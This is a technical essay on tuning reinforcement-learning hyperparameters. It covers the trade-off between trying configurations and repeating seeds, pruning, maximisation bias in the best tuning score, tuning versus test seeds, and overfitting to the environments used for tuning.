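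In *Quantity vs. Quality*, Hertel, Baldi and Gillen (2020) tested the trade-off between trying more configurations and training each one on more seeds. They used PPO on two small tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum. Every tuner could train 100 agents. Random search used one, three or five seeds per configuration, so with five seeds it could try only 20 configurations. The other tuners included several based on Gaussian processes. To judge each search, they retrained its chosen configuration on 20 seeds and averaged the results. They repeated every search 40 times on the first task and 15 times on the second, far more than most comparisons of tuners do.

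None of the tuners was TPE. The closest was a Gaussian process with expected improvement, which can have a similar problem. It measures improvement against the best score so far, so if that score was lucky, the search can get stuck around it. *Noisy expected improvement* reduces the problem by treating past scores as uncertain. It draws many plausible sets of true averages for the configurations already tried, calculates the improvement over the best average in each set, and then averages those improvements.

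The table gives the average reward over training after 25 and 100 training runs (higher is better).

| Tuner | Pole, 25 runs | Pole, 100 runs | Pendulum, 25 runs | Pendulum, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy expected improvement | 149.7 | 158.3 | −474.7 | −387.3 |
| Expected improvement, 1 seed | 136.5 | 148.5 | −497.2 | −467.5 |
| Expected improvement, 3 seeds | 93.7 | 151.9 | −553.1 | −436.9 |
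| Random search, 1 seed | 112.0 | 139.1 | −481.8 | −449.3 |
| Random search, 3 seeds | 85.6 | 123.0 | −546.1 | −490.2 |
| Random search, 5 seeds | 69.6 | 105.7 | −694.0 | −444.6 |

Noisy expected improvement had the best average on both tasks at every budget. Hertel and colleagues also conclude that repeating configurations does not help. That is clearly right for 25 runs, but the results for 100 runs are mixed. Expected improvement did slightly better with three seeds than with one on both tasks, and random search did about as well with five seeds as with one on the pendulum. Results from different searches overlapped a good deal, so these small differences may be noise. Still, they suggest that repetition becomes more worthwhile once a search has covered enough configurations.

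Two features of the experiment favoured trying many different configurations. First, the search space for the pole task allowed any discount factor from 0 to 1, so 90% of random configurations had a discount factor below 0.9, and good configurations were probably rare. Second, the tuners based on Gaussian processes finished by choosing the configuration with the best predicted average, rather than the one with the highest observed score. The prediction draws on neighbouring trials, so it is less vulnerable to one lucky run. TPE does not predict averages, so its users cannot choose this way without fitting another model.

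Eimer and colleagues tuned PPO on Acrobot and SAC on the pendulum with 1, 3, 5 or 10 seeds per configuration, then tested the chosen configurations on ten new seeds. They found that results generally got worse beyond three seeds. For random search on the pendulum, the average cost (the negative return, so lower is better) was 168 with one seed, 159 with three, 398 with five and 150 with ten.

The jump to 398 is more likely due to chance than to using five seeds. Random search draws its configurations without using the scores, so averaging over more seeds cannot, in the long run, worsen its choice among the same number of configurations. The standard deviation across searches was 486, which suggests that one or two very bad searches raised the average. The evidence against more seeds is stronger for the other two tuners, whose test results on Acrobot mostly got worse as the number of seeds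 rose, though the experiment does not show why.

### Two published TPE searches

Researchers have made very different choices when using TPE on reinforcement learning. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (Simon, Libin and Mees, 2025) tuned agents that learn to break into simulated computer networks. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) tuned agents that learn with help from an existing controller. Both papers used TPE in Optuna with a *median pruner*, which stops a trial early if it does worse than the median of earlier trials at the same point in training.

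| | Penetration testing (2025) | Expert guidance (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trials per algorithm | 250 | 30 per task |
| Training runs per trial | 1 | 20 |
| Steps per run | up to 5 million | up to 1 million |
| Most steps a search could use | 1.25 billion | 600 million |
| Score of a trial | mean return over 100 evaluation episodes | interquartile mean of final returns over 20 seeds |
| Earliest pruning | after the second evaluation, at 2 million steps | after 300,000 steps |
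| After the search | retrain the best configuration on 5 control seeds | retrain the top 5 on 50 seeds each, then the winner on 50 to 100 new seeds |

The 100 evaluation episodes in the penetration-testing search accurately measure how good one trained agent is. Because they all use the same agent, they don't show how good another agent trained with the same configuration would be, so a configuration can still score highly because of a lucky training run. Simon and colleagues deliberately varied the seed between trials so that the search could not adapt to one fixed seed, but they still trained each configuration only once.

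With 20 seeds per trial, one lucky run has little effect on the score. But the interquartile mean also drops the five lowest results, so a configuration that fails on 4 of 20 seeds scores close to one that never fails.

Training each configuration with 20 seeds leaves room for only a small number of configurations. In 30 trials, even random search would have a 79% chance of trying one of the best 5%, but a much smaller chance of finding a rarer one. With 250 trials, it would almost certainly find one of the best 5% and have a 92% chance of finding one of the best 1%. The penetration-testing search was therefore more likely to include an excellent configuration, although that configuration would have been harder to identify from the results.

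After the search, Berthelot and colleagues retrained five candidates before choosing one, so they could replace a configuration that had scored well by luck with a better one. Simon and colleagues chose a configuration first and then retrained it on control seeds, which can show that the choice was bad but not which configuration would have been better. The two approaches can be combined. For example, a search with 250 single runs could be followed by retraining the top five configurations on 50 seeds each, for another 250 runs.

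### Pruning and slow learners

Pruning saves a lot of compute. In Berthelot and colleagues' experiments, the search was allowed up to 2.4 times as many full training runs as retraining the top five, but it took only 14% more GPU time (about 295 hours against 258), probably in large part because of early stopping.

Pruning can stop a trial that looks weak early but would have ended up best. For instance, one of the invented agents in the first section returned 0, 20, 60, 100 and 120 at five checks. If the median of earlier trials at the second check is 60, a median pruner that starts there stops this agent at 20, before it can reach 120. Optuna also ranks pruned trials below completed ones, so the slow configuration usually ends up in the bad group, and TPE becomes less likely to suggest similar configurations.

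Pruning can distort a comparison between algorithms even if each has its own search. Separate searches do prevent an algorithm from being penalized for learning slowly overall, because its trials are compared only with each other. But suppose algorithm A works best with a low learning rate, which gives a slow start and a high final return, while algorithm B's best configurations lead from the beginning. Pruning removes A's best configurations and keeps B's, so the final comparison is between B at its best and a version of A that learns quickly but reaches a lower return.

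A longer warm-up before pruning reduces the risk. Both published searches let every trial complete 30% to 40% of its training first. Averaging over seeds also helps, because a single run may start badly by chance.

The evidence on how often pruning discards good configurations is mixed. Eimer and colleagues found that good configurations tended to learn quickly in their sweeps, and concluded that tuners that judge partial runs should have few problems, although judging early from one seed is risky because individual seeds sometimes crashed. In the earlier results from Zhang and colleagues and Obando-Ceron and colleagues, however, rankings often changed between short and long training, which suggests that pruning could discard good configurations.

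Hertel and colleagues included *successive halving*, a tuner that relies heavily on pruning. It starts many configurations on a small budget, keeps the best fraction, gives the survivors more training and repeats. On the pole task, it beat random search with one seed after 25 training runs, 125.2 to 112.0, but fell behind after 100, 134.4 to 139.1. It was also slightly behind after 100 runs on the pendulum. The tuning objective was the average reward over all of training, which already favours fast learners. Pruning might do worse when the objective is the final return.

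### How tuners compare on reinforcement learning

If noise misleads tuners that learn from earlier scores, their advantage over random search should shrink. The available comparisons mostly fit this expectation, but the main ones did not include TPE.

Eimer and colleagues tuned PPO on three bodies from the Brax simulator, and IDAAC, a relative of PPO, on three games from Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. Each tuner had a budget of 16 or 64 full runs. The researchers repeated every search three times, using five seeds for tuning and ten new ones for testing. The baselines were the settings each agent's creators had published. IDAAC's creators had used 810 runs to find theirs, but nobody has reported how the Brax settings were found.

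The best tuner was DEHB, which combines an evolutionary search with short trial runs. The table gives average ranks (1 is best).

| | Brax, 16 runs | Brax, 64 runs | Procgen, 16 runs | Procgen, 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEHB | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Published settings | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Random search | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 |

DEHB matched or beat settings that had taken far more runs to find, which is good evidence that automatic tuning is worth using. The size of the saving is less certain because it is unclear whether the 64 and 810 runs count seeds separately. If each of the 64 is one configuration trained on all five tuning seeds, they amount to 320 training runs. Ranks over only three tasks per column are a coarse measure and do not show how large the differences in return were.

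Becktepe and colleagues found smaller differences when they compared random search, population-based training, SMAC (a form of Bayesian optimisation) and SMAC combined with Hyperband. They tuned DQN, PPO and SAC on tasks from a set of 21 environments, with a budget of 32 full training runs per search and three seeds per configuration. Both versions of SMAC beat the other two tuners on DQN. On PPO no tuner was clearly ahead, and on SAC random search did about as well as SMAC. SMAC usually beats random search in ordinary machine learning, and Becktepe and colleagues suggest that irregular search spaces like the one on CartPole may explain the weaker results here. Noise is another possible reason, since a lucky score can affect only random search's final choice, but it can also lead SMAC to search the wrong region.

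*ULTHO* (2025), which compares tuners for PPO, used the same four tuners and two others as baselines, again without TPE. Direct evidence on TPE is therefore still limited and comes mainly from the three reinforcement-learning tasks in AgentHPOBench.

Replaying TPE on stored results would be one way to get more evidence. In *HPO-RL-Bench*, Shala, Arango and colleagues (2024) trained six algorithms on 22 environments with every combination of values in a small search space and saved the learning curves. A tuner can look up a configuration's result instead of training an agent, so researchers can repeat a search thousands of times with almost no compute. However, the search space has at most three hyperparameters per algorithm. Each configuration also has only three seeds, and one that scored well on them by chance will do so in every replay.

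### Repeating only the promising trials

A fixed number of seeds wastes runs on configurations that are obviously bad. Che, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization for Risk-Aware AutoRL*, introduced ERAHBO, a tuner that decides during the search how often to repeat each trial. It also looks for configurations that are reliable as well as good. Its objective is

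$$\mathrm{MV}(x) = f(x) - \alpha\,\rho^2(x)$$

where *f*(*x*) is the average return of configuration *x*, ρ²(*x*) is the variance between training runs, and α sets how much the user dislikes variance.

ERAHBO fits one Gaussian process to the averages and another to the variances, and uses both to make an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of each configuration's MV. It picks the configuration with the highest optimistic estimate and trains it twice. If the optimistic estimate then falls below the highest pessimistic estimate among earlier configurations, ERAHBO moves on. Otherwise it keeps training the configuration, up to a total of 20 runs in the experiments. Suppose an earlier configuration almost certainly has an MV of at least 600. If a new one could still plausibly have an MV of 900 after two runs, ERAHBO trains it again. If its optimistic estimate is down to 580 after five runs,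 ERAHBO drops it and skips the other 15.

A lucky first run does much less harm in ERAHBO than in TPE. When a configuration scores high, ERAHBO runs the same configuration again, whereas TPE tries new ones nearby.

Che and colleagues tested ERAHBO on 19 pairs of algorithm and environment. For each pair, they had trained 512 configurations on 50 seeds, and the tuners drew from these stored results. They mainly compared it with RAHBO, an older method with the same objective but a fixed number of runs per configuration, either 2 or 20. ERAHBO had the best average rank, 1.79, against 2.37 for RAHBO with 2 runs and 2.42 with 20. It beat both versions on only 7 of the 19 pairs, and its lead over the version with 2 runs was not statistically significant. Its main advantage is that users don't have to choose the number of runs, which helps because 2 worked better in some environments and 20 in others.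 ERAHBO did poorly on several grid-world tasks where few configurations work at all. Without a good configuration to compare against, it doesn't drop the bad ones early.

A tuner that ignores variance came last, with a rank of 3.42. This is weak evidence against ignoring variance, because the ranking used MV, which this tuner is not designed to maximise, and because the tuner had to train every configuration 20 times.

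One drawback of the objective is that its ranking of configurations depends on the scale of the rewards. With α = 0.5, a configuration with an average of 10 and a variance of 1 has an MV of 9.5, and one with an average of 12 and a variance of 4 has an MV of 10, so the second ranks higher. Multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies the averages by 10 but the variances by 100, so the MVs become 50 and −80 and the first ranks higher. Variance also penalises unusually good runs as much as unusually bad ones, so somebody who mainly wants to avoid failed runs may prefer to penalise the failure rate directly.

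Che and colleagues did not compare ERAHBO with TPE. ERAHBO's rule for repeating trials needs estimates of each configuration's average and variance, which TPE does not produce. TPE users can get part of the benefit by retraining the top few configurations, as Berthelot and colleagues did. This can prevent a configuration from being selected because of one lucky trial, but it cannot recover the trials that TPE has already run in the wrong region.

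## Why the best score found in tuning is too high

The configuration with the best score in a search usually scores lower when retrained on new seeds. The tuner picked it for having the highest score, and luck helps produce the highest score. The highest of several noisy scores therefore tends to exceed the true average of the configuration that produced it, an error called *maximisation bias*. It affects grid search and manual tuning as well as TPE, and it can occur even when the chosen configuration really is the best one.

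### The proof

Let $\mu_h$ be the true average return of configuration $h$, and $\bar G_h$ its average over the seeds in its trial. A single score is unbiased, so $\mathbb{E}[\bar G_h] = \mu_h$. The highest score is not. Let $h^*$ be the configuration with the highest true average. Then

$$\max_h \bar G_h \;\geq\; \bar G_{h^*}$$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_h \bar G_h\big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\big[\bar G_{h^*}\big] = \mu_{h^*} = \max_h \mu_h$$

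The first line holds because the highest score is at least as high as the score of any configuration, including the best one. Averaging both sides gives the second line.

The two sides are equal only if the best configuration always gets the top score. The bias is therefore close to zero when one configuration is far ahead of the rest, and largest when many are tied. The tuner may also pick a configuration with a lower true average than $h^*$. The top score then exceeds that configuration's true average by more than it exceeds the true average of $h^*$.

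### How large the bias is

Suppose every configuration has a true average score of 100, with a standard deviation of 20 between seeds, and each trial's score is the mean of 3 seeds. The standard error of a trial's score is then 20/√3, or about 11.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 10 is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true average, and the highest of 100 is 2.51 above it. The best score is therefore about 18 points too high on average after 10 trials, and about 29 points too high after 100.

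If a researcher gives a new algorithm 100 trials and the baseline 10, and reports the best score of each, the new algorithm leads by 11 points on average. The two agents are identical. (Equal numbers of trials would remove the gap here, though not in every comparison.)

The table gives the average error for other choices.

| Seeds per trial | Best of 10 trials | Best of 100 trials | Best of 1,000 trials |
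|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 50 | 65 |
| 3 | 18 | 29 | 37 |
| 10 | 10 | 16 | 20 |
| 30 | 6 | 9 | 12 |

The bias grows slowly with the number of trials and shrinks with the square root of the number of seeds. A search with 100 trials on 3 seeds and one with 10 trials on 30 seeds both take 300 training runs, but the bias is 29 points in the first and 6 in the second. The smaller bias alone is a poor reason to prefer the second search, because it may not try a good configuration in only 10 trials. An inflated score is easy to replace afterwards by retraining the best configuration on new seeds.

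Patterson and colleagues measured how often the error occurs with a real algorithm. They repeated a sweep 1,000 times for DQN on Mountain Car, a small task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. The sweep varied the learning rate, the refresh interval of the target network and the size of the replay buffer. In about 96% of the sweeps, the best score was higher than the true average of the best configuration tested.

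With symmetric noise, the best score in a sweep with one clear winner would be too high half of the time, and in a sweep with *n* tied winners it would be too high with probability 1 − 0.5ⁿ. Four or five tied configurations would produce a rate of about 96%. This rate measures only how often the score is too high, so the errors could be small or large.

Selecting seeds has the same effect as selecting configurations. If somebody trains one configuration from the example on 30 seeds and reports only the best five, the reported average is about 129 instead of 100. Patterson and colleagues came across this problem when they tried to reproduce the HalfCheetah results from the paper that introduced SAC. With 30 seeds and the published settings, their average return was lower than the original and their runs varied more. Adding 10,000 steps of random actions at the start, which the original code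 included but the paper did not mention, brought the average close to the published one. The spread between runs matched the published spread best when they also kept only the best 5 of their 30 seeds.

This doesn't show that anyone selected seeds for the original paper, because its five runs could be close together by chance. But a reader of a five-seed result cannot tell whether the runs are close by chance or because the seeds were selected.

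### When TPE picks the trials

The proof assumes that the list of configurations doesn't depend on the scores. That is true of grid search and random search, but TPE uses each score to decide what to try next, so the inequality can fail.

Suppose luck adds or subtracts exactly 10 points with equal probability, and a tuner has two trials. Its first configuration has a true average of 100. If it scores 110, the tuner tries a neighbour with a true average of 130, which scores 120 or 140. If it scores 90, the tuner moves far away, to a configuration with a true average of 50. The best score is 130 on average in the first case and 90 in the second, or 110 overall. The best true average among the configurations tried is 130 in the first case and 100 in the second, or 115 overall. The best score is therefore 5 points too *low* on average, because the tuner leaves a good area after an unlucky score,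 and that score remains the best one.

The example is contrived. In a search with dozens of trials, several configurations usually have a realistic chance of scoring highest, which pushes the bias upwards again. An upward bias is therefore very likely in a TPE search, but not mathematically guaranteed.

The bias also has an upper limit, which still holds with TPE. If every trial uses new seeds, a search of 100 trials contains 100 independent draws of luck, whether TPE or random search chose the configurations. The best score cannot exceed the best true average by more than the luckiest draw, which is worth 29 points on average in the example. So if all configurations are equally noisy, TPE cannot raise the bias above 29 points, which is the bias when they all have the same true average.

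But TPE can bring the bias closer to that limit, because many of its trials cluster near the best configuration found so far. Suppose 5% of the search space has a true average of 100 and the rest has 40. Of 100 random trials, about 5 are in the good region. The others are too far behind to win by luck, so the best score is effectively the best of 5, which is about 13 points too high. If TPE places 50 of its 100 trials in the good region, the best score is effectively the best of 50, which is about 26 points too high. Both searches end with an agent whose true average is 100, but TPE's tuning score is about 13 points higher. In practice TPE may also find a better configuration, so part of its higher score may be real, but the tuning scores are not enough to determine how much.

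The limit of 29 points no longer applies if some configurations are noisier than others. In the previous section's example, the unstable half of the search space had an average return of 500 and a standard deviation of 300. If 50 single-run trials are in that half, the best scores about 1,175. If TPE moves 80 of 100 trials there, the best score rises to about 1,228. In both cases the winning configuration's true average is 500, so a configuration from the stable half, which averages 700, would have been better.

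When every trial uses the same seeds, some of the luck is common to all configurations, for instance when a seed produces easy starting positions. This shared luck raises or lowers all the scores together, so it doesn't help one configuration beat another. If it accounts for half of the variance in the scores, the bias for 100 tied configurations falls from 29 points to about 20.

Luck may also be specific to a particular seed in a particular part of the search space. If neighbouring configurations share this luck, TPE can exploit it. A configuration that happens to succeed on seed 1 enters the good group, one of its neighbours also succeeds on seed 2, and the search gradually collects configurations that suit only the tuning seeds. Random search can find such a configuration by chance, but it doesn't use earlier results to choose later ones. Using new seeds for each trial keeps TPE from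 learning these seed-specific patterns, which is a good reason to vary the seeds, as Simon and colleagues did in their penetration-testing search.

### Evidence from tuning with fixed data

The closest well-studied case is tuning in *supervised learning*, in which a program learns from labelled examples. The tuner scores every configuration on the same validation examples, much like a search that uses the same seeds for every configuration.

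Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, separated two causes of validation scores that are too high: picking the luckiest of many configurations, and the tuner proposing configurations that increasingly suit the validation examples. To isolate the second, they repeated the search 100 times and, at each step, averaged the gap between validation and test scores over all the configurations proposed at that step. Because this average includes every proposed configuration, not just the winners, picking winners cannot be the cause if the gap grows during the search.

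For SMAC, they found signs of such growth on 41 of 48 classification datasets. There was surprisingly little on 16 regression datasets, where the program predicts a number. The total error was modest. On the 29 datasets with two classes, the configuration SMAC finally chose was on average 3.3 percentage points less accurate on test data than on validation data.

The best score can be too high even when the tuner has chosen well. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) defines the two problems separately. *Meta-overfitting* is the gap between the chosen configuration's validation score and its true performance. *Overtuning* occurs when the final choice truly performs worse than a configuration the search had ranked best earlier. If every score is too high by the same amount, there is meta-overfitting but no overtuning.

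Schneider and colleagues reanalysed the results of several large tuning studies and found no overtuning in about 60% of the searches. In about 10%, the final choice was worse than the first configuration or the default. These shares leave out the many searches in which tuning hardly improved the test score.

They also compared random search with SMAC and HEBO. The two Bayesian tuners overtuned slightly more often, but the resulting loss was smaller, and HEBO chose better configurations overall. If the same holds for TPE, it may choose better configurations than random search even though its tuning scores are less trustworthy.

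One of their results bears on whether to reuse seeds. In one setting, drawing a new validation split for every trial increased the inflation in the winner's score by 0.055 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the chosen configurations were truly better by about 0.006. This fits the reasoning about shared luck. With new splits, luck differs between configurations, which raises the highest score, but no configuration can win by suiting one fixed split. Across all settings, though, new splits made overtuning slightly more common, so the benefit does not hold in general.

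*Meta-overfitting and Overtuning of Small Language Models Binary Classification Task Fine-tuning* (Agbaria, 2026) used either TPE or random search to tune hyperparameters for fine-tuning four small language models on two tasks, in 480 searches of 30 trials each. Both meta-overfitting and overtuning appeared with every combination of task, model and tuner, and both grew as the search went on. The choice of tuner also appeared to affect their size. The searches were short and used fixed validation data, so they are weak evidence about long searches or about agents.

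There seems to be no published measurement of how far TPE's tuning scores overstate the performance of reinforcement-learning agents. Anyone who runs TPE and then retrains the best configuration on new seeds already has the tuning score and the retrained score, and only needs to publish both.

### Tuning seeds and test seeds

The best evidence from reinforcement learning concerns tuners other than TPE. In the Acrobot and pendulum experiment from the previous section, Eimer and colleagues used random search, DEHB and PB2 (a form of population-based training). They scored the winning hyperparameters on the *tuning seeds*, which the tuner used to choose them, and on separate *test seeds*.

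The table gives the average cost on the tuning seeds and then on the test seeds (lower is better).

| Task and tuner | 1 tuning seed | 3 tuning seeds | 5 tuning seeds | 10 tuning seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, DEHB | 70.6 → 341.3 | 76.2 → 381.1 | 79.3 → 465.1 | 156.0 → 464.8 |
| Acrobot, PB2 | 305.3 → 353.7 | 301.2 → 411.3 | 228.5 → 471.8 | 404.9 → 474.4 |
| Acrobot, random search | 77.8 → 136.8 | 88.2 → 98.8 | 89.2 → 116.8 | 108.3 → 100.1 |
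| Pendulum, DEHB | 111.5 → 150.5 | 125.0 → 144.8 | 127.3 → 350.2 | 742.4 → 318.6 |
| Pendulum, PB2 | 77.8 → 840.7 | 133.3 → 171.0 | 134.0 → 661.3 | 282.0 → 468.6 |
| Pendulum, random search | 88.6 → 168.3 | 150.7 → 159.0 | 134.8 → 397.8 | 144.5 → 150.2 |

In 22 of the 24 comparisons, the agents did worse on the test seeds than on the tuning seeds. Both exceptions used ten tuning seeds, where maximisation bias should be smallest. The ranking of the tuners also depends on which set of seeds is used to compare them. With one tuning seed on Acrobot, where lower scores are better, DEHB scored slightly better than random search on the tuning seeds (70.6 vs. 77.8) but far worse on the test seeds (341.3 vs. 136.8). On the pendulum, PB2 with one tuning seed had the best tuning score and by far the worst test score.

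Random search behaves roughly as the theory predicts. On Acrobot, an agent loses one point per step, and an episode lasts at most 500 steps. If successful agents need about 78 steps, one failed run in seven would give an average of about 136.8. A configuration that fails that often will usually succeed on a single tuning seed, so its tuning score won't reflect the failures. Tuning on three seeds instead of one shrinks the gap between the tuning and test scores from 59 to 11 points on Acrobot and from 80 to 8 on the pendulum. The gap on the pendulum is larger with five seeds than with three, probably because of one or two bad searches.

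DEHB's results on Acrobot are harder to explain. More tuning seeds should reduce the bias, but the gap was 271 points with one seed and 386 with five. An average test cost of 465 is so close to the limit of 500 that at most about one run in ten can have been good. The chance that such a configuration does well on all five tuning seeds is about 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. DEHB cannot have tried more than 1,000 configurations, because its budget equalled ten full training runs and its shortest trials were a hundredth of a run. Picking the luckiest configuration is therefore not enough to explain the gap.

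One possible explanation is that DEHB, which creates new configurations from successful old ones, gradually adapted to a fixed list of tuning seeds. That would also explain why random search had much smaller gaps on the same task. Another possible explanation is that the agents trained differently in the search than in the test. The experiment can't distinguish between the two. If DEHB did adapt to the seeds, TPE may do the same, since it also looks for new configurations near successful ones.

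Tuning on ten seeds worked poorly partly because the searches themselves went worse. The configurations DEHB selected on the pendulum had an average cost of 742 even on the tuning seeds, compared with 112 when it used one seed. Eimer and colleagues conclude that scoring on many seeds makes the search substantially harder, although it can reduce overfitting to the tuning seeds. They recommend at least five tuning seeds in their checklist, even though they found that test results generally got worse beyond three.

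The problem also appeared in the larger experiments, where the hyperparameters PB2 selected for the Procgen game Bigfish did about five times worse on the test seeds than on the tuning seeds.

Eimer and colleagues also warn against comparing a new method's score on its tuning seeds with a baseline's score on test seeds. In the example with 100 tied configurations, such a comparison would put the new method 29 points ahead of an identical baseline. They add that readers can rarely tell whether a paper has done this, because few papers report their tuning seeds.

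### A fair score for the chosen configuration

The standard remedy is a *two-stage procedure*. The experimenter first tunes the algorithm and picks a configuration, then trains that configuration on new seeds, usually many more than before, and reports only the new results. The new seeds had no influence on the choice, so the average score on them is an unbiased estimate of the configuration's true average.

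In the example, the winner of 100 trials has a tuning score of about 129. Retraining it on 100 test seeds would give an average near 100, with a standard error of 2. Including the tuning runs in the test average to save compute would bring back some of the bias. With three tuning runs that average 129 and 30 new runs that average 100, the combined average is 102.6.

The test seeds give a fair estimate only if nobody uses them to choose a configuration. If a researcher sees a disappointing test result, picks another configuration and tests it on the same seeds, those seeds have become tuning seeds. The same problem arises when a researcher retrains several finalists and picks the best. If five tied configurations each get 50 new runs, the best average is still about 3 points too high. Berthelot and colleagues avoided this error in their TPE experiments by training the winning finalist again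 on new seeds.

In supervised learning, a separate test set uses up data that could have improved training or tuning. In reinforcement learning, a simulated environment can supply new runs for testing, limited mainly by the experimenter's compute. For a robot or a data centre's cooling system, new runs may not be possible.

A safeguard that takes less compute is to choose the configuration with the best predicted average score, as the Gaussian-process tuners did in the experiments by Hertel and colleagues. Schneider and colleagues list this as a promising remedy. TPE doesn't predict this average, but its users can compare the top-scoring configuration with similar ones. If the top configuration scored 129 and a dozen very similar ones averaged 100, luck probably raised its score. This is only a rough check, because similar configurations can score very differently in reinforcement learning.

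### How good is the algorithm at its best?

The goal in many papers is to estimate how well an algorithm *can* perform, and a fair score for the chosen configuration doesn't measure that. Suppose an algorithm has only two configurations, with true averages of 106 and 100, and the same noise and three tuning seeds as before. Tuning picks the worse one 36% of the time. On average, the chosen configuration's tuning score is about 110 and its test score is about 104. The algorithm's best is 106, so the tuning score overestimates it and the test score underestimates it.

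Patterson and colleagues make this criticism of the two-stage procedure and add that it can give false confidence. If tuning selects the worse configuration and the experimenter trains it on 100 test seeds, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 96 to 104. That interval is accurate for this configuration, but a reader who applies it to the algorithm would rule out the correct value of 106. They also object, crediting Jordan and colleagues, that the procedure wastes the training runs from the search, since the final result doesn't use them.

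They suggest repeating the entire procedure with new seeds, perhaps 100 times, and reporting the average and spread of the results. The spread would include the uncertainty about which configuration scores highest. But with 100 configurations and 10 seeds each, 100 repetitions would take 100,000 training runs.

Their alternative, which needs less computation, is *bootstrapping*, which imitates new data by resampling the data at hand. The experimenter trains every configuration 10 times. A computer then randomly draws 10 results with replacement from each configuration's 10 runs, averages them, and records the highest average across configurations. It repeats this many times. Resampling requires no further training, so the whole procedure takes 1,000 runs.

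In this form, bootstrapping adds to the bias. Each configuration's observed average stands in for its true average in the resampling, so by the same two-line proof, the expected highest resampled average is at least the highest observed average, which was already too high. With 100 tied configurations and 10 runs each, the ordinary best score is about 16 points too high, and the bootstrapped estimate about 22. Resampling is still useful for testing the choice of configuration. The choice is fairly secure if one configuration wins in 95% of the resamples, but close to arbitrary if twenty configurations share the wins.

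When a computer draws 10 runs with replacement from the original 10, it leaves out about three or four on average. It can remove the upward bias by choosing the winning configuration from the runs it drew and scoring that configuration only on the runs it left out. Like the two-stage procedure, this estimates the true average of the configuration that tuning selects. The estimate, like the ordinary test score, still tends to fall below the true average of the algorithm's best configuration.

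Different questions therefore need different estimates:

| Question | Estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| How good is the chosen configuration? | its average on new test seeds | none on average |
| What does this tuner usually achieve with this budget? | repeat the search, test every winner on new seeds and average the results | none on average |
| How good is the best configuration tried? | the highest tuning score | too high |
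| How good is the best configuration tried? | the winner's average on new test seeds | too low |

The last two estimates give a rough range for the best configuration among those tried, although either can be wrong by chance. They don't limit what an untried configuration could achieve.

Bootstrapping has another weakness with TPE because it resamples the scores but keeps the list of configurations fixed. If the early scores had been different, TPE would have tried other configurations. The only direct way to include that uncertainty is to repeat the whole search with new seeds for both the tuner and the agents. Ten searches of 100 trials, with three seeds per trial, take 3,000 training runs, and testing each of the ten winners on 30 new seeds adds 300. If that takes too much compute, a single search whose winner is tested on new seeds can still show how good that agent is, but not how much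 the result depended on luck in the search.

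## When agents are tuned on the environment that judges them

If a tuned agent keeps its score on new test seeds, the score was not just luck. But this test covers only the environment, training length and performance measure used in tuning, and the agent's hyperparameters may not suit any others.

Suppose a configuration scores 940 during tuning and averages 900 on 100 new seeds. In the other environments where somebody wants to use it, it averages 600 on the same scale. The shortfall has two parts:

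$$940 - 600 = (940 - 900) + (900 - 600)$$

Maximisation bias accounts for the 40 points, and evaluating with new seeds corrects it. The other 300 points arise because the settings suit the tuning environment better than other environments, which no number of new seeds in the tuning environment would reveal.

*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) repeats a 2011 definition from Whiteson and colleagues: an algorithm has overfit an environment if it performs well there but poorly over a target distribution of environments. The 300 points therefore can't be called overfitting until someone specifies the target distribution. The paper suggests that researchers who train teams of agents may have overfit SMAC, a set of small StarCraft battles, because many papers test on a single environment and the same maps keep reappearing, but it does not measure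 the effect.

### Why there is no validation split

In supervised learning, the usual protection is to compare the learned functions on validation examples held back from training. Patterson and colleagues explain in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* why this doesn't work for an agent that learns online. The agent has no dataset to divide, and the experimenter wants to score the learning itself rather than a finished function. The experimenter can measure that only while the agent is learning in the environment where it will be used.

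Some environments can be split into separate parts for training and testing. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built CoinRun, a game with levels generated by a program, to train agents on some levels and test them on others. The agents overfit the training levels to a surprising extent. This split tests the trained policy, but to test the choice of hyperparameters too, an experimenter would need a third set of levels just for tuning.

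Patterson and colleagues suggest treating environments as training examples and the tuner as the learning algorithm. With six environments, the experimenter tunes on five, tests the chosen configuration on the sixth, and repeats this until each environment has been the test once. The average of the six results estimates how well a configuration chosen this way would perform in a new environment. Patterson and colleagues knew of nobody who had tried this, and they warn that it may have its own biases. The method also needs a set of environments that resemble the target, which the operator of a water treatment plant, for example, does not have.

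There is some evidence from outside reinforcement learning that evaluating algorithms on tasks they weren't tuned on can change the results. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, studied image classifiers that learn a sequence of tasks. They tuned each algorithm on tasks made from one dataset and evaluated it on similar tasks made from another. In more than 8,000 experiments, most of the leading algorithms failed to reach the performance reported for them.

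### Three practices and what they support

Researchers mostly tune in one of three ways, and a good result means something different in each case.

| Practice | What a good result supports | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Tune separately in every environment | The algorithm can reach this score here, after a search here | How it does where nobody can run a search |
| Tune in a few environments, then freeze the settings | Settings from these environments work in the others | Whether a different choice of tuning environments would have worked as well |
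| Choose one configuration using all environments | A single configuration works across this set | Whether it works outside the set |

Tuning on a few Atari games goes back to *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), the paper that turned the games into a benchmark. It used five games for tuning and design: Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders. It drew 50 others at random from 123 suitable games for the final evaluation. This is close to a proper split between tuning and test data, with games in place of examples.

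*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced DQN, used one configuration for seven games as evidence that the method was robust. Clipping the rewards during training helped the same learning rate suit games with very different scores. The one exception to the shared configuration was in Space Invaders, where the agent chose an action on every third frame instead of every fourth, because the lasers' blinking made them invisible at the usual interval.

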